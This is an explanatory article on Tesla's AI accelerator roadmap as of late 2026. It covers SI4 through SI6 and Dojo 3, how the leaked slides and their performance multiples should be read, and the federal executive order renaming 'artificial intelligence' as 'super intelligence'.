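# Tesla's November 2026 chip roadmap: the SI6 accelerator, the SI name and a Dojo 3 for space

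## What AI chips does Tesla design, and what are they for?

Tesla, the American maker of electric cars, also designs processors for artificial intelligence (AI). Its inference chips run finished AI software in its cars and will soon do so in its humanoid robot, Optimus. Its training chips are for the data centres where Tesla develops that software. Tesla has no working chip factory yet, so companies such as Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC manufacture its designs.

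The first inference chip Tesla designed reached customers in 2019, in a car computer called Hardware 3, or HW3. Its successor, in new cars since 2023, was first called HW4, then "AI4", and is now SI4, short for "Super Intelligence". SI5 and SI6, until recently "AI5" and "AI6", are still to come. *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* (Tom's Hardware, November 6, 2026) describes a roadmap that uses the new names and includes D3, or Dojo 3, the planned third generation of Tesla's training chip.

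Elon Musk is chief executive of both Tesla and SpaceX, which builds rockets and satellites. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026 and runs it as a wholly owned subsidiary, as Carlson and Grush reported in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (2026). Tesla is a separate company, but it sells batteries to xAI, puts Grok in some of its cars, and announced a $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists $2.0 billion spent on SpaceX equity, presumably the same stake after the takeover. Tesla and SpaceX also plan a joint chip factory in Austin, Texas, to make one type of chip for cars and robots and a high-power type for space. Musk expects xAI to use most of the output, which partly explains why Tesla's chip plans include satellites.

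### Training and inference

A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using millions or billions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the network on an example, such as a clip of driving video, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large collection of examples. Inference runs the finished network on new input, such as live video from a car's cameras, without changing the weights.

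The arithmetic is much the same in both cases, but the working conditions differ. A car computer runs on the car's battery, has little room for cooling, and must produce an answer in a fraction of a second, with or without a mobile signal. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, a reference page on the HW3 processor, Tesla's engineers had to stay within 100 watts so that the new computer could replace the old one in existing cars. WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*, reporting from a 2019 engineering conference, adds that they wanted the chip to run efficiently at a "batch size" of one, which means processing each input on its own. Data-centre chips usually process many inputs together, because each weight fetched from memory can then be used for the whole batch. A car that waited to collect a batch of images would brake late. A walking robot also needs to react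 quickly, and its battery is much smaller.

Training has no such deadline, but the job is far too big for one chip. Thousands of chips share it, and after each step they must combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next, so the links between the chips matter about as much as the chips' speed. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists two training clusters in Texas, Cortex 1 at more than 90 megawatts and Cortex 2 at more than 115. By contrast, the HW3 computer draws 72 watts running its full software, so the power for Cortex 1 could run about 1.25 million of them.

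The uses of inference chips and training chips overlap somewhat. SI5 is an inference chip, but on November 22, 2026, Musk named Optimus and Tesla's training clusters as the first places it would be used, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw* (2026). Training clusters also do a lot of inference. For example, reinforcement learning, one stage in training Tesla's driving software, involves repeatedly running the network, scoring what it does, and then adjusting its weights.

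### How to read a chip's specifications

Chipmakers like to quote speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. HW3 is a convenient example because the sum is public. Each HW3 chip has two neural processing units, the blocks that do the network's arithmetic. Each unit is a grid of 96 by 96 small circuits, and on every tick of the clock each circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which counts as two operations. The clock ticks two billion times a second:

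96 × 96 × 2 × 2 billion ≈ 36.86 trillion operations per second, or 36.86 TOPS.

This is a peak. It assumes that every circuit has fresh numbers to work on at every tick, which real software rarely manages.

The sum also leaves out the number format the circuits use. HW3 multiplies 8-bit integers (INT8), which can take only 256 different values. Floating-point formats such as FP8 or FP32 use some of their bits for an exponent to cover a much wider range, and engineers count operations on them in FLOPS rather than TOPS. Simpler formats need smaller circuits and less energy. According to WikiChip, a 32-bit floating-point addition takes roughly nine times the power of a 32-bit integer one, which is largely why Tesla chose integers. 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese account of the Tom's Hardware report, lists two speeds for Rubin, a current data-centre chip from Nvidia, the leading supplier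 of AI processors: 50 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion FLOPS) for inference in a 4-bit format and 17.5 in 8-bit or 6-bit formats. Because the format can change the same chip's figure almost threefold, a performance figure is hard to interpret without it.

Memory is often the tighter limit. SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself, takes up so much area that designers can include only a little. Each neural processing unit in HW3 has 32 mebibytes of it and reads 384 bytes per clock cycle, or 768 gigabytes a second. The main memory sits on separate chips and holds 8 gibibytes, 256 times as much, but delivers only about 68 gigabytes a second to the entire processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the usual choice for data-centre chips, falls between the two. It consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package, and it holds much more than SRAM and is much faster than ordinary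 main memory.

A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Samsung's foundry business made both HW3 and SI4. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller one generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Most packages hold one processor die, while a multi-chip module (MCM) holds several. SI4 comes in a conventional package, and Tesla plans an MCM for SI5.

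### The computers in the cars: HW3 and SI4

Tesla's first driver-assistance computers used other companies' chips, from the Israeli firm Mobileye in 2014 and from Nvidia in 2016. Tesla formed its own chip team in February 2016 and was already working on a replacement when the Nvidia computer went into cars. It sent the design to Samsung for manufacture in August 2017, received working samples that December, and began shipping the chip in volume in cars in March 2019. The chip has 6 billion transistors and is made on a 14-nanometre process. More advanced processes were available, but Tesla chose this one for its cost and because it had the ready-made circuit designs Tesla needed.

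The 72 TOPS often quoted for HW3, usually without explanation, is the rating of one chip, which has two processing units at 36 TOPS each (73.7 TOPS in total before rounding). Every HW3 computer has two chips, so eeNews Europe's *Tesla and Nvidia spar over best FSD chip* put the whole board at 144 TOPS. Confusion over these figures goes back to the launch, when MIT Technology Review's *Tesla says its new self-driving chip will help make its cars autonomous* attributed 36 trillion operations a second to the chip, which is the figure for one of its two units.

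Even the 144 TOPS figure is a little misleading as a measure of what the car can do. In the 2019 design, both chips receive the same camera data and each makes its own plan for the car's next move. A separate safety circuit compares the plans, and the car acts only if they agree. Each chip also has its own power supply and copy of the operating system. The second chip lets the car carry on if the first fails, so a network designed to run this way has to fit into one chip's 72 TOPS.

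SI4 kept the arrangement of two chips per car and moved to a 7-nanometre-class process. Although it is in millions of cars, Tesla has not published its computing performance, memory capacity or power consumption. Musk has said it is three to eight times as powerful as HW3, and 快科技 multiplies the 72 TOPS of a single HW3 chip by those figures to get a range of 216 to 576 TOPS. If Musk was comparing single chips, that range is an estimate for one SI4 chip, not the car's two-chip computer.

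SI4 mainly runs a package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and navigates on most roads, but the driver has to watch and be ready to take over. Tesla says in a footnote to the name that FSD "does not make the vehicle autonomous". FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a report on Tesla's third-quarter results. Tesla counts outright purchases in that total and does not separate HW3 cars from SI4 cars.

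The gap between the two computers affects the software they run. SI4 cars run version 14 of FSD, but Tesla had to make a "lite" edition for HW3 by distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The latest FSD release fills SI4's memory, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026), a Chinese report from June. In April, Musk had announced an interim version, "AI4.1", with twice the memory and about 10% more computing power, for production in 2027.

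Tesla also operates a taxi service, Robotaxi, with no one at the wheel in some cities. In July 2026 it listed six such cities, three in Texas and three in Florida, while its San Francisco service still had safety drivers. The Cybercab, a two-seat car built for the purpose, joined the service in Austin on September 3, reportedly with a computer close to SI4's. By the end of September, the service had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres.

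Musk argues from this sort of progress that SI4 is already enough to make cars safer than human drivers, so the new chips can go to robots and data centres first. He has yet to show that SI4 does this in privately owned cars. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that unsupervised driving in customers' cars is promised for 2027. The skipped question was about upgrades for owners of HW3 cars, whose computers were also sold as sufficient for full self-driving.

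### Why Tesla designs chips and still buys Nvidia's

Tesla originally said it designed its own chip because in 2016 nobody sold what it needed. At the 2019 launch, Musk called Nvidia a great company but said its hardware was too generalized for Tesla, DV Hardware reported. 42how's *Tesla's AI Advancements* recounts his later argument that Nvidia has to satisfy many different customers, while Tesla's chip team has only one. This lets the team leave out features Tesla doesn't need. For example, the neural processing unit in HW3 has only eight instructions, including the stop instruction.

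By Tesla's own measurements, the resulting computer processed 21 times as many camera frames per second as the Nvidia-based one before it, while using about a quarter more power. It also cost about 20% less per car, and Pete Bannon, a leader of the chip project, said the saving was paying for the development. The economics depend on volume, because the cost of a design is spread over all the chips made. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026, which at two chips per car is nearly a million chips in three months.

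Nvidia immediately disputed the comparison. In *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, it objected that Tesla had compared its two-chip computer with a single Nvidia chip meant for driver assistance. It argued that the fair comparison was with its Pegasus computer, which had 320 TOPS to Tesla's 144. Nvidia was right about the mismatch, but that doesn't mean Tesla chose badly, because Tesla had to limit power use and cost, and a TOPS total includes neither. A more lasting concern is that specialised hardware becomes outdated along with the software it was made for. The HW3 instructions suit convolutional networks, the standard type for image recognition at the time, and the owners of HW3 cars are the ones now getting the lite edition.

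Tesla still relies on Nvidia chips for training. In 2023 it switched on a cluster of 10,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip, and it has since stated its capacity in "H100 equivalents". Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost* put the Cortex cluster at 81,000 of these in October 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, Tesla listed more than 100,000 for Cortex 1 and more than 130,000 for Cortex 2, though the Cortex 2 figure included capacity still to come. The unit measures computing power, so the figures do not show how many processors Tesla has bought or from whom. Most of the processors are almost certainly Nvidia's, because Dojo 3 is still in development.

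Tesla has a weaker case for designing its own chips for training than for cars. It needs far fewer training chips, so each one has to carry more of the design cost, and general-purpose hardware is less of a drawback in a data center with a hundred megawatts to spare than in a car. Tesla says it is trying anyway in order to reduce the cost of training over time. It says it also wants to manufacture chips because Musk expects Tesla and SpaceX to need more of them than the industry's existing and planned factories can deliver.

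## What did the November 2026 roadmap say, and how firm is its source?

According to the roadmap, SI6 will have 80 times the compute of SI4 and about nine times its memory, and Dojo 3 will get a new design built around HBM. Tom's Hardware published these details on November 6, 2026, under a headline saying that Tesla had unveiled them. It is unclear who presented the roadmap slides, at what event or when, and neither Tesla nor Musk appears to have confirmed or disowned them. The slides are probably genuine, since most of their content matches what Musk had already said in public, but a forger could have put much of it together from those statements.

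### Where the slides came from

Tom's Hardware credits the roadmap image to Tesla, but this doesn't establish that Tesla released it, because news sites also credit a company for pictures that someone else copied from its material. The site also quotes a social-media post whose writer had noticed the new chip names in "this latest presentation" and connected them with President Trump's wish to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The writer doesn't identify the presentation. Tesla's annual shareholder meeting, an obvious occasion for such slides, seems to have come a month too late. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026) covered it on December 6.

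Two other outlets wrote about the roadmap within two days, but both relied on Tom's Hardware, so their reports are not independent confirmation. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), a Russian report from November 7, cites Tom's Hardware as its source and has a stock photograph in place of the slide. 快科技's Chinese report of November 8 credits Tom's Hardware in its opening line.

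快科技 is also inconsistent about how the roadmap became public. Its headline uses 流出, which usually means "leaked", but in the first sentence Tesla "disclosed" the roadmap, and the article later refers to an "alleged" Tesla slide. The word "alleged" may well come from the English article, in which case Tom's Hardware was less sure of the slide than its headline suggests.

### What the slides listed

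In the table, "Slide" marks what the three outlets attribute to the roadmap, "Musk" marks his earlier statements, and "Estimate" marks a journalist's calculation or assumption. "Reported" marks details from the coverage where it is unclear whether they were on the slides.

| | SI4 | SI5 | SI6 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Slide: the baseline. Estimate: 216 to 576 TOPS | Musk: 40 times SI4 "by some metrics". Estimate: 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS | Slide: 80 times SI4. Estimate: 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS | No figure |
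| Memory | Estimate: 16 GB | Reported: 6 times SI4, or 96 GB | Slide: 9 times SI4 (8 times in one passage). Estimate: 144 GB | Slide: stacked HBM, no capacity |
| Process node | Slide: 5nm-class. Reported: 7nm-class | Slide: 3nm-class at TSMC, 2nm-class at Samsung | Slide: 2nm-class | No entry |
| Packaging | Reported: conventional single-chip package | Slide: MCM | Reported: MCM | Slide: chiplets, with 2.5D and 3D packaging |
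| Stated use | Slide: current baseline for FSD | Musk: Optimus and training clusters first | Musk: Optimus and training clusters first, cars later | Slide: training; optimised for "space" and scalability |

The TOPS estimates for SI5 and SI6 are a rough range for SI4 multiplied by 40 and 80, so they are no more reliable than that range. They also don't show what kind of performance the multiples measure.

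Musk had already used the 40-fold figure for SI5 on Tesla's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, qualified with "by some metrics", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. Coverage of the roadmap presents the figure as Tesla's expectation but does not make clear whether it also appeared on the slides.

The "multi-chip" packaging entry for SI5 presumably refers to a processor and its memory sharing one module, rather than several processors joined together. When Tesla taped out the chip, meaning that it sent the finished design for its first manufacture, Musk posted pictures of it. Mujtaba, in *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures*, describes a single large die in the middle that does all the computing, with 12 memory modules around it. This reading of "multi-chip" assumes that the production version looks the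 same.

D3 is the roadmap's biggest departure from Tesla's earlier hardware. A chiplet is a small die designed to work with others in one package. 2.5D packaging places the dies side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring, while 3D packaging stacks them. Tesla's first Dojo system instead joined 25 large D1 processors into a single unit that relied on SRAM, with 11 GB in total.

The stated purpose of D3 is less clear. ServerNews translates D3's first design aim as the physical room the system takes up, then adds that D3 is apparently also meant to work in outer space. Both readings probably come from the English word "space".

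### What they left out

The roadmap has no TOPS or FLOPS figure for any of the four chips, and no number format. Its multiples are relative to SI4, whose performance Tesla has never published. IT之家 says SI4 had about 500 TOPS when it was introduced, but compares this with 144 TOPS for HW3, which is the total for that computer's two chips. The 500 is therefore probably also a total for two chips, or about 250 TOPS each.

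There don't seem to be any power figures on the slides either. 快科技 expects SI5 to draw 250 to 800 watts depending on the application, but it doesn't attribute that range to the roadmap and gives no range for SI6 or D3. Even 250 watts is two and a half times what Tesla allowed for the whole HW3 computer. Without power figures, a reader can't tell how much of the promised gain would come from better efficiency and how much from using more electricity, which matters a great deal for a walking robot or a satellite.

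The type of memory in SI5 is also unclear. 快科技 gives a bandwidth of 768 to 1,536 gigabytes per second, depending on whether Tesla uses GDDR6 or GDDR7, two generations of the fast memory common on graphics cards. But IT之家 reported in June that SI5 would use LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X, low-power memory of the sort used in phones. If that is right, the bandwidth estimate assumes the wrong type of memory.

The coverage gives 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for SI6 but does not attribute it to the slides. That is later than Musk promised in November 2025, when he said high-volume production of SI5 would come in 2027 and SI6 would follow in 2028, according to Tesla North's *Tesla AI5 Chip Coming in 2027, AI6 to Follow in 2028* (2025). EconoTimes attributes two SI5 dates to a "roadmap", with tape-out in April 2026 and volume production in April 2027. It doesn't identify the document, and the coverage of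 the November slides doesn't include those dates, so "roadmap" may just mean Tesla's plans in general.

The roadmap is least complete on D3. ServerNews notes that Tesla gave no details of its computing power, memory capacity, process node or schedule. The roadmap therefore describes how Tesla intends to assemble D3 but gives no figures for comparing it with Nvidia's chips or D1.

Several other chips Musk has talked about also seem to be missing from the slides. One is "AI4.5", an interim chip for cars. In early December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had abandoned it, citing two people familiar with the matter. That would fit a roadmap that goes straight from SI4 to SI5, but the slides may just have left out interim versions. There is also no sign of "AI6.5", which Musk announced in the spring as a follow-up to SI6. ServerNews mentions "AI7", "AI8"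 and "AI9", but only as chips Musk had earlier said Tesla would build.

### Mistakes and conflicting figures

The slide's clearest mistake is about SI4, the only chip on the roadmap that is already in cars. The slide puts it on a 5-nanometre-class process, but 快科技, following Tom's Hardware, says that Samsung makes it on a 7-nanometre-class process and treats the slide as wrong. Tesla should know how its own chip is made, so the mistake is a reason, though a weak one, to doubt that the slide is an official document that an engineer had checked. Companies do put mistakes in presentations, and this one doesn't affect the new chips or the multiples.

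快科技 reports SI6's memory as nine times SI4's in one paragraph and eight times in another, then gives the total as 144 GB. With SI4 at 16 GB, nine times is 144 GB and eight times is 128 GB. ServerNews, working from the same English article, also reports nine times. The "eight" is therefore most likely an error in the reporting rather than in the slides.

The 16 GB starting point is an assumption, but other figures support it. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026) gives the two-chip SI4 computer about 32 GB, or 16 GB per chip. It also gives SI5 about 96 GB, which is six times 16 GB. The memory multiples therefore seem to compare SI5 with a single SI4 chip rather than the pair in a car.

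### How well they fit what Tesla and Musk have said

Tesla was already using the new name when the slides appeared. On October 28, IT之家's *弃用AI改称SI* (2026) reported that the company had replaced "FSD Computer" with "SI Computer" in several places in the owner's manuals for the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck. Tesla had not formally announced new chip names, but the manuals are its own documents, so they are better evidence for the change than the slides are. They are less useful as evidence that the slides are real, because the same article predicted that the next chips would probably be called SI5 and SI6. Anyone who had read it could have used those names on a roadmap nine days later.

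The same goes for the main performance figures. Musk had said that SI5 would be 40 times better than SI4 on some measures and that SI6 would double SI5's performance, which together imply an 80-fold gain over SI4. He had also said in 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would make slightly different versions of SI5. The roadmap's entries for SI5 and SI6 are therefore fairly reliable as a record of what Tesla was promising in November 2026, even if the slides turn out not to be official.

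Musk has talked about the chips several times since then, still using their old names. On November 22 a Tesla owner asked him when SI5 would reach new cars. He replied that it was going to Optimus and that "Cars will remain at AI4", as quoted in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026). IT之家 also uses the old names throughout its report on the shareholder meeting. This is only weak evidence against the slides, since people often keep using an old name out of habit and the manuals show that the change is real.

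The performance figures in these later statements look much lower than the roadmap's. At the shareholder meeting, Musk said one SI5 would have five times the computing power of two SI4 chips, or ten times that of one. Faisal reports that Tesla gave the same tenfold figure on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026. According to EconoTimes, Musk said SI5 would have about ten times the raw computing power, but up to 50 times the overall performance if Tesla designs the chip and its software together. The roadmap's multiples could therefore refer to overall performance on favourable tasks, in which case the later figures do not correct them. A firmer date for SI5 also came from the shareholder meeting, with volume production planned for the second quarter of 2027.

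None of this does much to confirm the details of D3. Mujtaba reports that Musk confirmed work on Dojo 3 when he announced the tape-out of SI5, so the project exists. But the chiplets, the stacked HBM and the stated design aims have no comparable support in Musk's earlier remarks about the chips. For now, the only source for them is a set of slides of unknown origin.

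## Why are the chips now called SI instead of AI?

Tesla does not appear to have explained the new names, but they fairly clearly come from President Trump's campaign, begun in late September 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Musk took it up in early October. By early November, Tesla was using "SI" on a social-media account, in its owner's manuals and on the slides with the new chip roadmap. No law required the change, and it does not affect the chips.

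### From a speech to an executive order

Trump proposed the term on September 22 in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) quotes Trump telling the assembly that US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would switch to "the much more accurate term". He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and Stanciuc found no mention of any other consultation in the order that followed.

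On September 29, Trump met technology executives, including Musk, at the White House and signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The executives signed a separate accord the same day, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

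Some coverage confused the order with the accord. Stanciuc describes a page of the order signed by Trump, Musk and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so that page probably came from the accord. Musk's signature is therefore poor evidence that he had already agreed to rename anything.

### What the order requires

The president's executive order directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the instruction applies only to new material, so agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. Statutes still use "artificial intelligence", because only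 Congress can amend them.

The order takes its definition of super intelligence from the existing definition of AI in federal law, so it does not create a new category of technology either. The definition covers any machine-based system that can pursue goals set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Chatbots, many spam filters and the driver-assistance software in a 2019 Tesla all meet it.

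Companies, states and Congress can still use whichever term they like, but Trump has put pressure on them. Frank (2026), in *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, attributes SpaceX's decision to a request Trump made to technology companies. Trump has also called people who keep using the old term "the enemy", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

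Businesses that deal with the government will see the new term anyway. Wiley expects it to spread to guidance and procurement documents. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations may have to keep track of two terms, "SI" in federal material and "AI" in state laws, contracts and their own policies, sometimes for the same system.

### The 60-day deadline

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days from the signing, until November 28, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of super intelligence. He was to consider whether to change references to AI in existing laws, and whether the president should take further action of his own.

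It is unclear whether Kratsios delivered the draft. None seems to have become public by early December, and on December 6 Giella was still giving the borrowed definition as the official meaning. But neither Wiley nor Dickey mentions any duty to publish the draft, so Kratsios may have delivered it on time. Wiley expected it to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council. In that speech, Kratsios stressed economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. Those points are more useful for understanding the administration's policy than for predicting what a legal definition would cover.

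### How far the term had spread by December

Giella found that federal officials were mostly complying with the order, although several large agencies used both terms. The State Department described Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the technology's supply chain, as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then wrote "AI" four times on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but the descriptions of half the 12 Office of Science projects on its list used "AI". Some of those uses were in project titles, which the researchers presumably chose, so they are weak evidence of resistance to the order. The White House's web page for the order had "Lead the World in AI" in its menu.

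Other agencies were still adopting the term. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, announced that it was updating its communications to include it. Officials also used it in speech. On November 13, during a nationwide halt to US flights, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be to blame. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember", before answering the question. Hendrix (2026), who describes the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin might have been joking.

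California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. The order matters a little for Tesla because state agencies regulate driverless cars in California.

There is less evidence that other companies have adopted the term. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) names Nvidia among the leaders of the rebranding, but a company can promote a term without renaming anything of its own. According to Giella, AI developers typically still write "superintelligence" as one word and use it to mean something much more advanced than today's ordinary software. Musk's companies are the clearest examples of businesses changing their own names to match Trump's term.

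### How the name reached Tesla

On October 4, Musk posted "No more AI" on X, his social network, and added that SI was better, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI*. A user asked whether SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, would become SpaceXSI, and Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change." He gave no date, and Reuters noted that the unit's X account still had its old name. This renaming was the most widely publicised, but there is less evidence that it happened than for the others, as there seems to be no later report that SpaceX made the change.

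Tesla made its changes more quietly. By October 9, it had renamed the X account for its AI work from TeslaAI to TeslaSI, as Imperatrice (2026) reported in *TeslaAI change de nom*. By October 28, it had also replaced the name "FSD Computer" in its owner's manuals. That name contained neither "artificial" nor "AI", so Tesla was doing more than swapping one term for the other. The chip names followed on the roadmap slides, which became public on November 6.

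The account and the manuals belong to Tesla, so those changes definitely took effect. Tesla has probably also adopted SI4, SI5 and SI6 as official chip names, but there are doubts about the slides, and Musk was still using the old names weeks later.

Musk's posts, the best evidence of his motive, suggest that he prefers the term, but the timing suggests that he would not have adopted it without Trump's campaign. He has business reasons to stay on good terms with the administration, because SpaceX sells launches to NASA and the military, and federal regulators oversee the safety of Tesla's cars. Nothing he has said publicly about the name shows that these reasons influenced his choice.

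### What the new name changes in the chips

The new name does not change the hardware. SI4 was already in millions of cars when it got its third name. A car built in 2024 has the same processor, memory and power consumption as before. Tesla can still improve it with software updates, as it could under the old name.

Tesla had also finished designing SI5 about five months before Trump's speech, and Musk had set the performance target for SI6 before the speech too.

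Buyers also can't tell from the name what the chips will be able to do. That depends largely on how the neural networks they run are designed and trained. The same chip could run a simple program that finds lane markings or a much more general model, as long as the model fits in its memory.

### The older meaning of superintelligence

Researchers were using "superintelligence" long before Trump's speech. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word widely known, uses it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Outperforming every person at a single task, such as chess or driving, is not enough to meet this definition. Bostrom was concerned with what would happen if people built such a system and could not control it, and much of the debate about AI safety still uses the word in his sense.

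Under the executive order, by contrast, a system only has to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and does not have to be better than people at anything. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised this conflict the day after Trump's speech, noting that the term already described hypothetical machines more capable than humans at a broad range of tasks.

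Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. This is a serious claim about a possible future system if "superintelligence" has Bostrom's meaning, but the order's definition also covers a vast number of existing systems, most of which people control without difficulty.

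Both meanings also came up in Congress. On September 23, a day after the UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) called "one type of AI". According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is broader than Bostrom's because it includes systems that only match people, but a car's driver-assistance software still falls far short of it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

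Under Sanders and Casar's plan, developers of other advanced AI would have to pause until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, and could then continue under supervision. The plan depends on distinguishing these systems from the superintelligence it would ban. The bill has its own definition of superintelligence, so the executive order could not accidentally widen the ban. The greater risk is confusion in public debate, where someone who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence could reasonably think of the "SI" in federal announcements or in a Tesla. The two terms sound the same in speech, although Trump's is written as two capitalised words and the industry's usually as one.

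### The arguments over the term

In the order, the administration argues that today's systems "far exceed" what people had in mind when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. The computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. Guy Zidkia, head of mylo AI, told Giella that the industry was moving from specialised programs to much more versatile systems, and that the new term reflected this shift.

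This is a reasonable argument about the most advanced models, which can now do intellectual work that few people can. It is a much weaker reason for the order, which gives the same name to every system that meets the old definition, including the kind of specialised programs Zidkia says the industry is leaving behind. Trump hinted at the older meaning on December 4, when he said the technology was "indeed super" but might sometimes be "too super", and that some care was needed.

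Critics also doubt that accuracy was the main aim. Lawler describes the label as part of an effort to change the story around a technology with a bad public image. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, sees real concern in the White House that a backlash against AI and data centres could slow economic growth and let China take the lead in technology. The experts in the article did not expect a new name to help much. A political motive would not make the term wrong, but it could explain why the administration chose one that sounds impressive over one that separates different kinds of system.

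In *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026), David Litt argues that the usual language already puts too much weight on "intelligence" and too little on "artifice". For Litt, the old name was too flattering, and the new one drops "artificial", the more useful word. This concern applies particularly to driver assistance, since a driver who overestimates the system may stop watching the road. No study seems to have tested whether the name "SI Computer" has that effect on Tesla owners.

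Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wants to keep SI distinct from AI. On December 1 he guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or close to "the high bar of super intelligence", not for artificial intelligence in general. One member cannot guarantee that for all of Congress, but if his usage prevailed, the software that SI4 runs in today's cars would not qualify for the name.

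## What does "80 times more compute" mean for SI6?

SI6 will probably not perform 80 times as many operations per second as SI4. Musk's statements about the chips imply that SI6's raw computing power will be 16 to 20 times SI4's, and that the rest of the gain depends on how much better the new design suits Tesla's software. An 80-fold increase in raw computing power could make SI6 faster than Nvidia's Rubin, but a 16- to 20-fold increase would leave it at between a tenth and two-thirds of Rubin's 8-bit speed.

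### How 72 TOPS becomes 46,080

快科技, following Tom's Hardware, gets its TOPS range for SI6 by taking its estimate for SI4, three to eight times the 72 TOPS of one HW3 chip, and multiplying it by the roadmap's 80:

72 × 3 × 80 = 17,280 TOPS

72 × 8 × 80 = 46,080 TOPS

The upper figure is 2.7 times the lower one only because Musk gave a range of "three to eight". He may have meant that the gain varies with the task, but it is unclear from his remark which end of the range applies to raw computing power.

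The true figure could also lie outside the range. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, worked out SI4's speed from its circuits instead. They describe three neural processing units per chip, where HW3 has two, each with the same grid of 96 by 96 multipliers and a slightly faster clock:

3 × 96 × 96 × 2 × 2.2 billion ≈ 121.65 TOPS.

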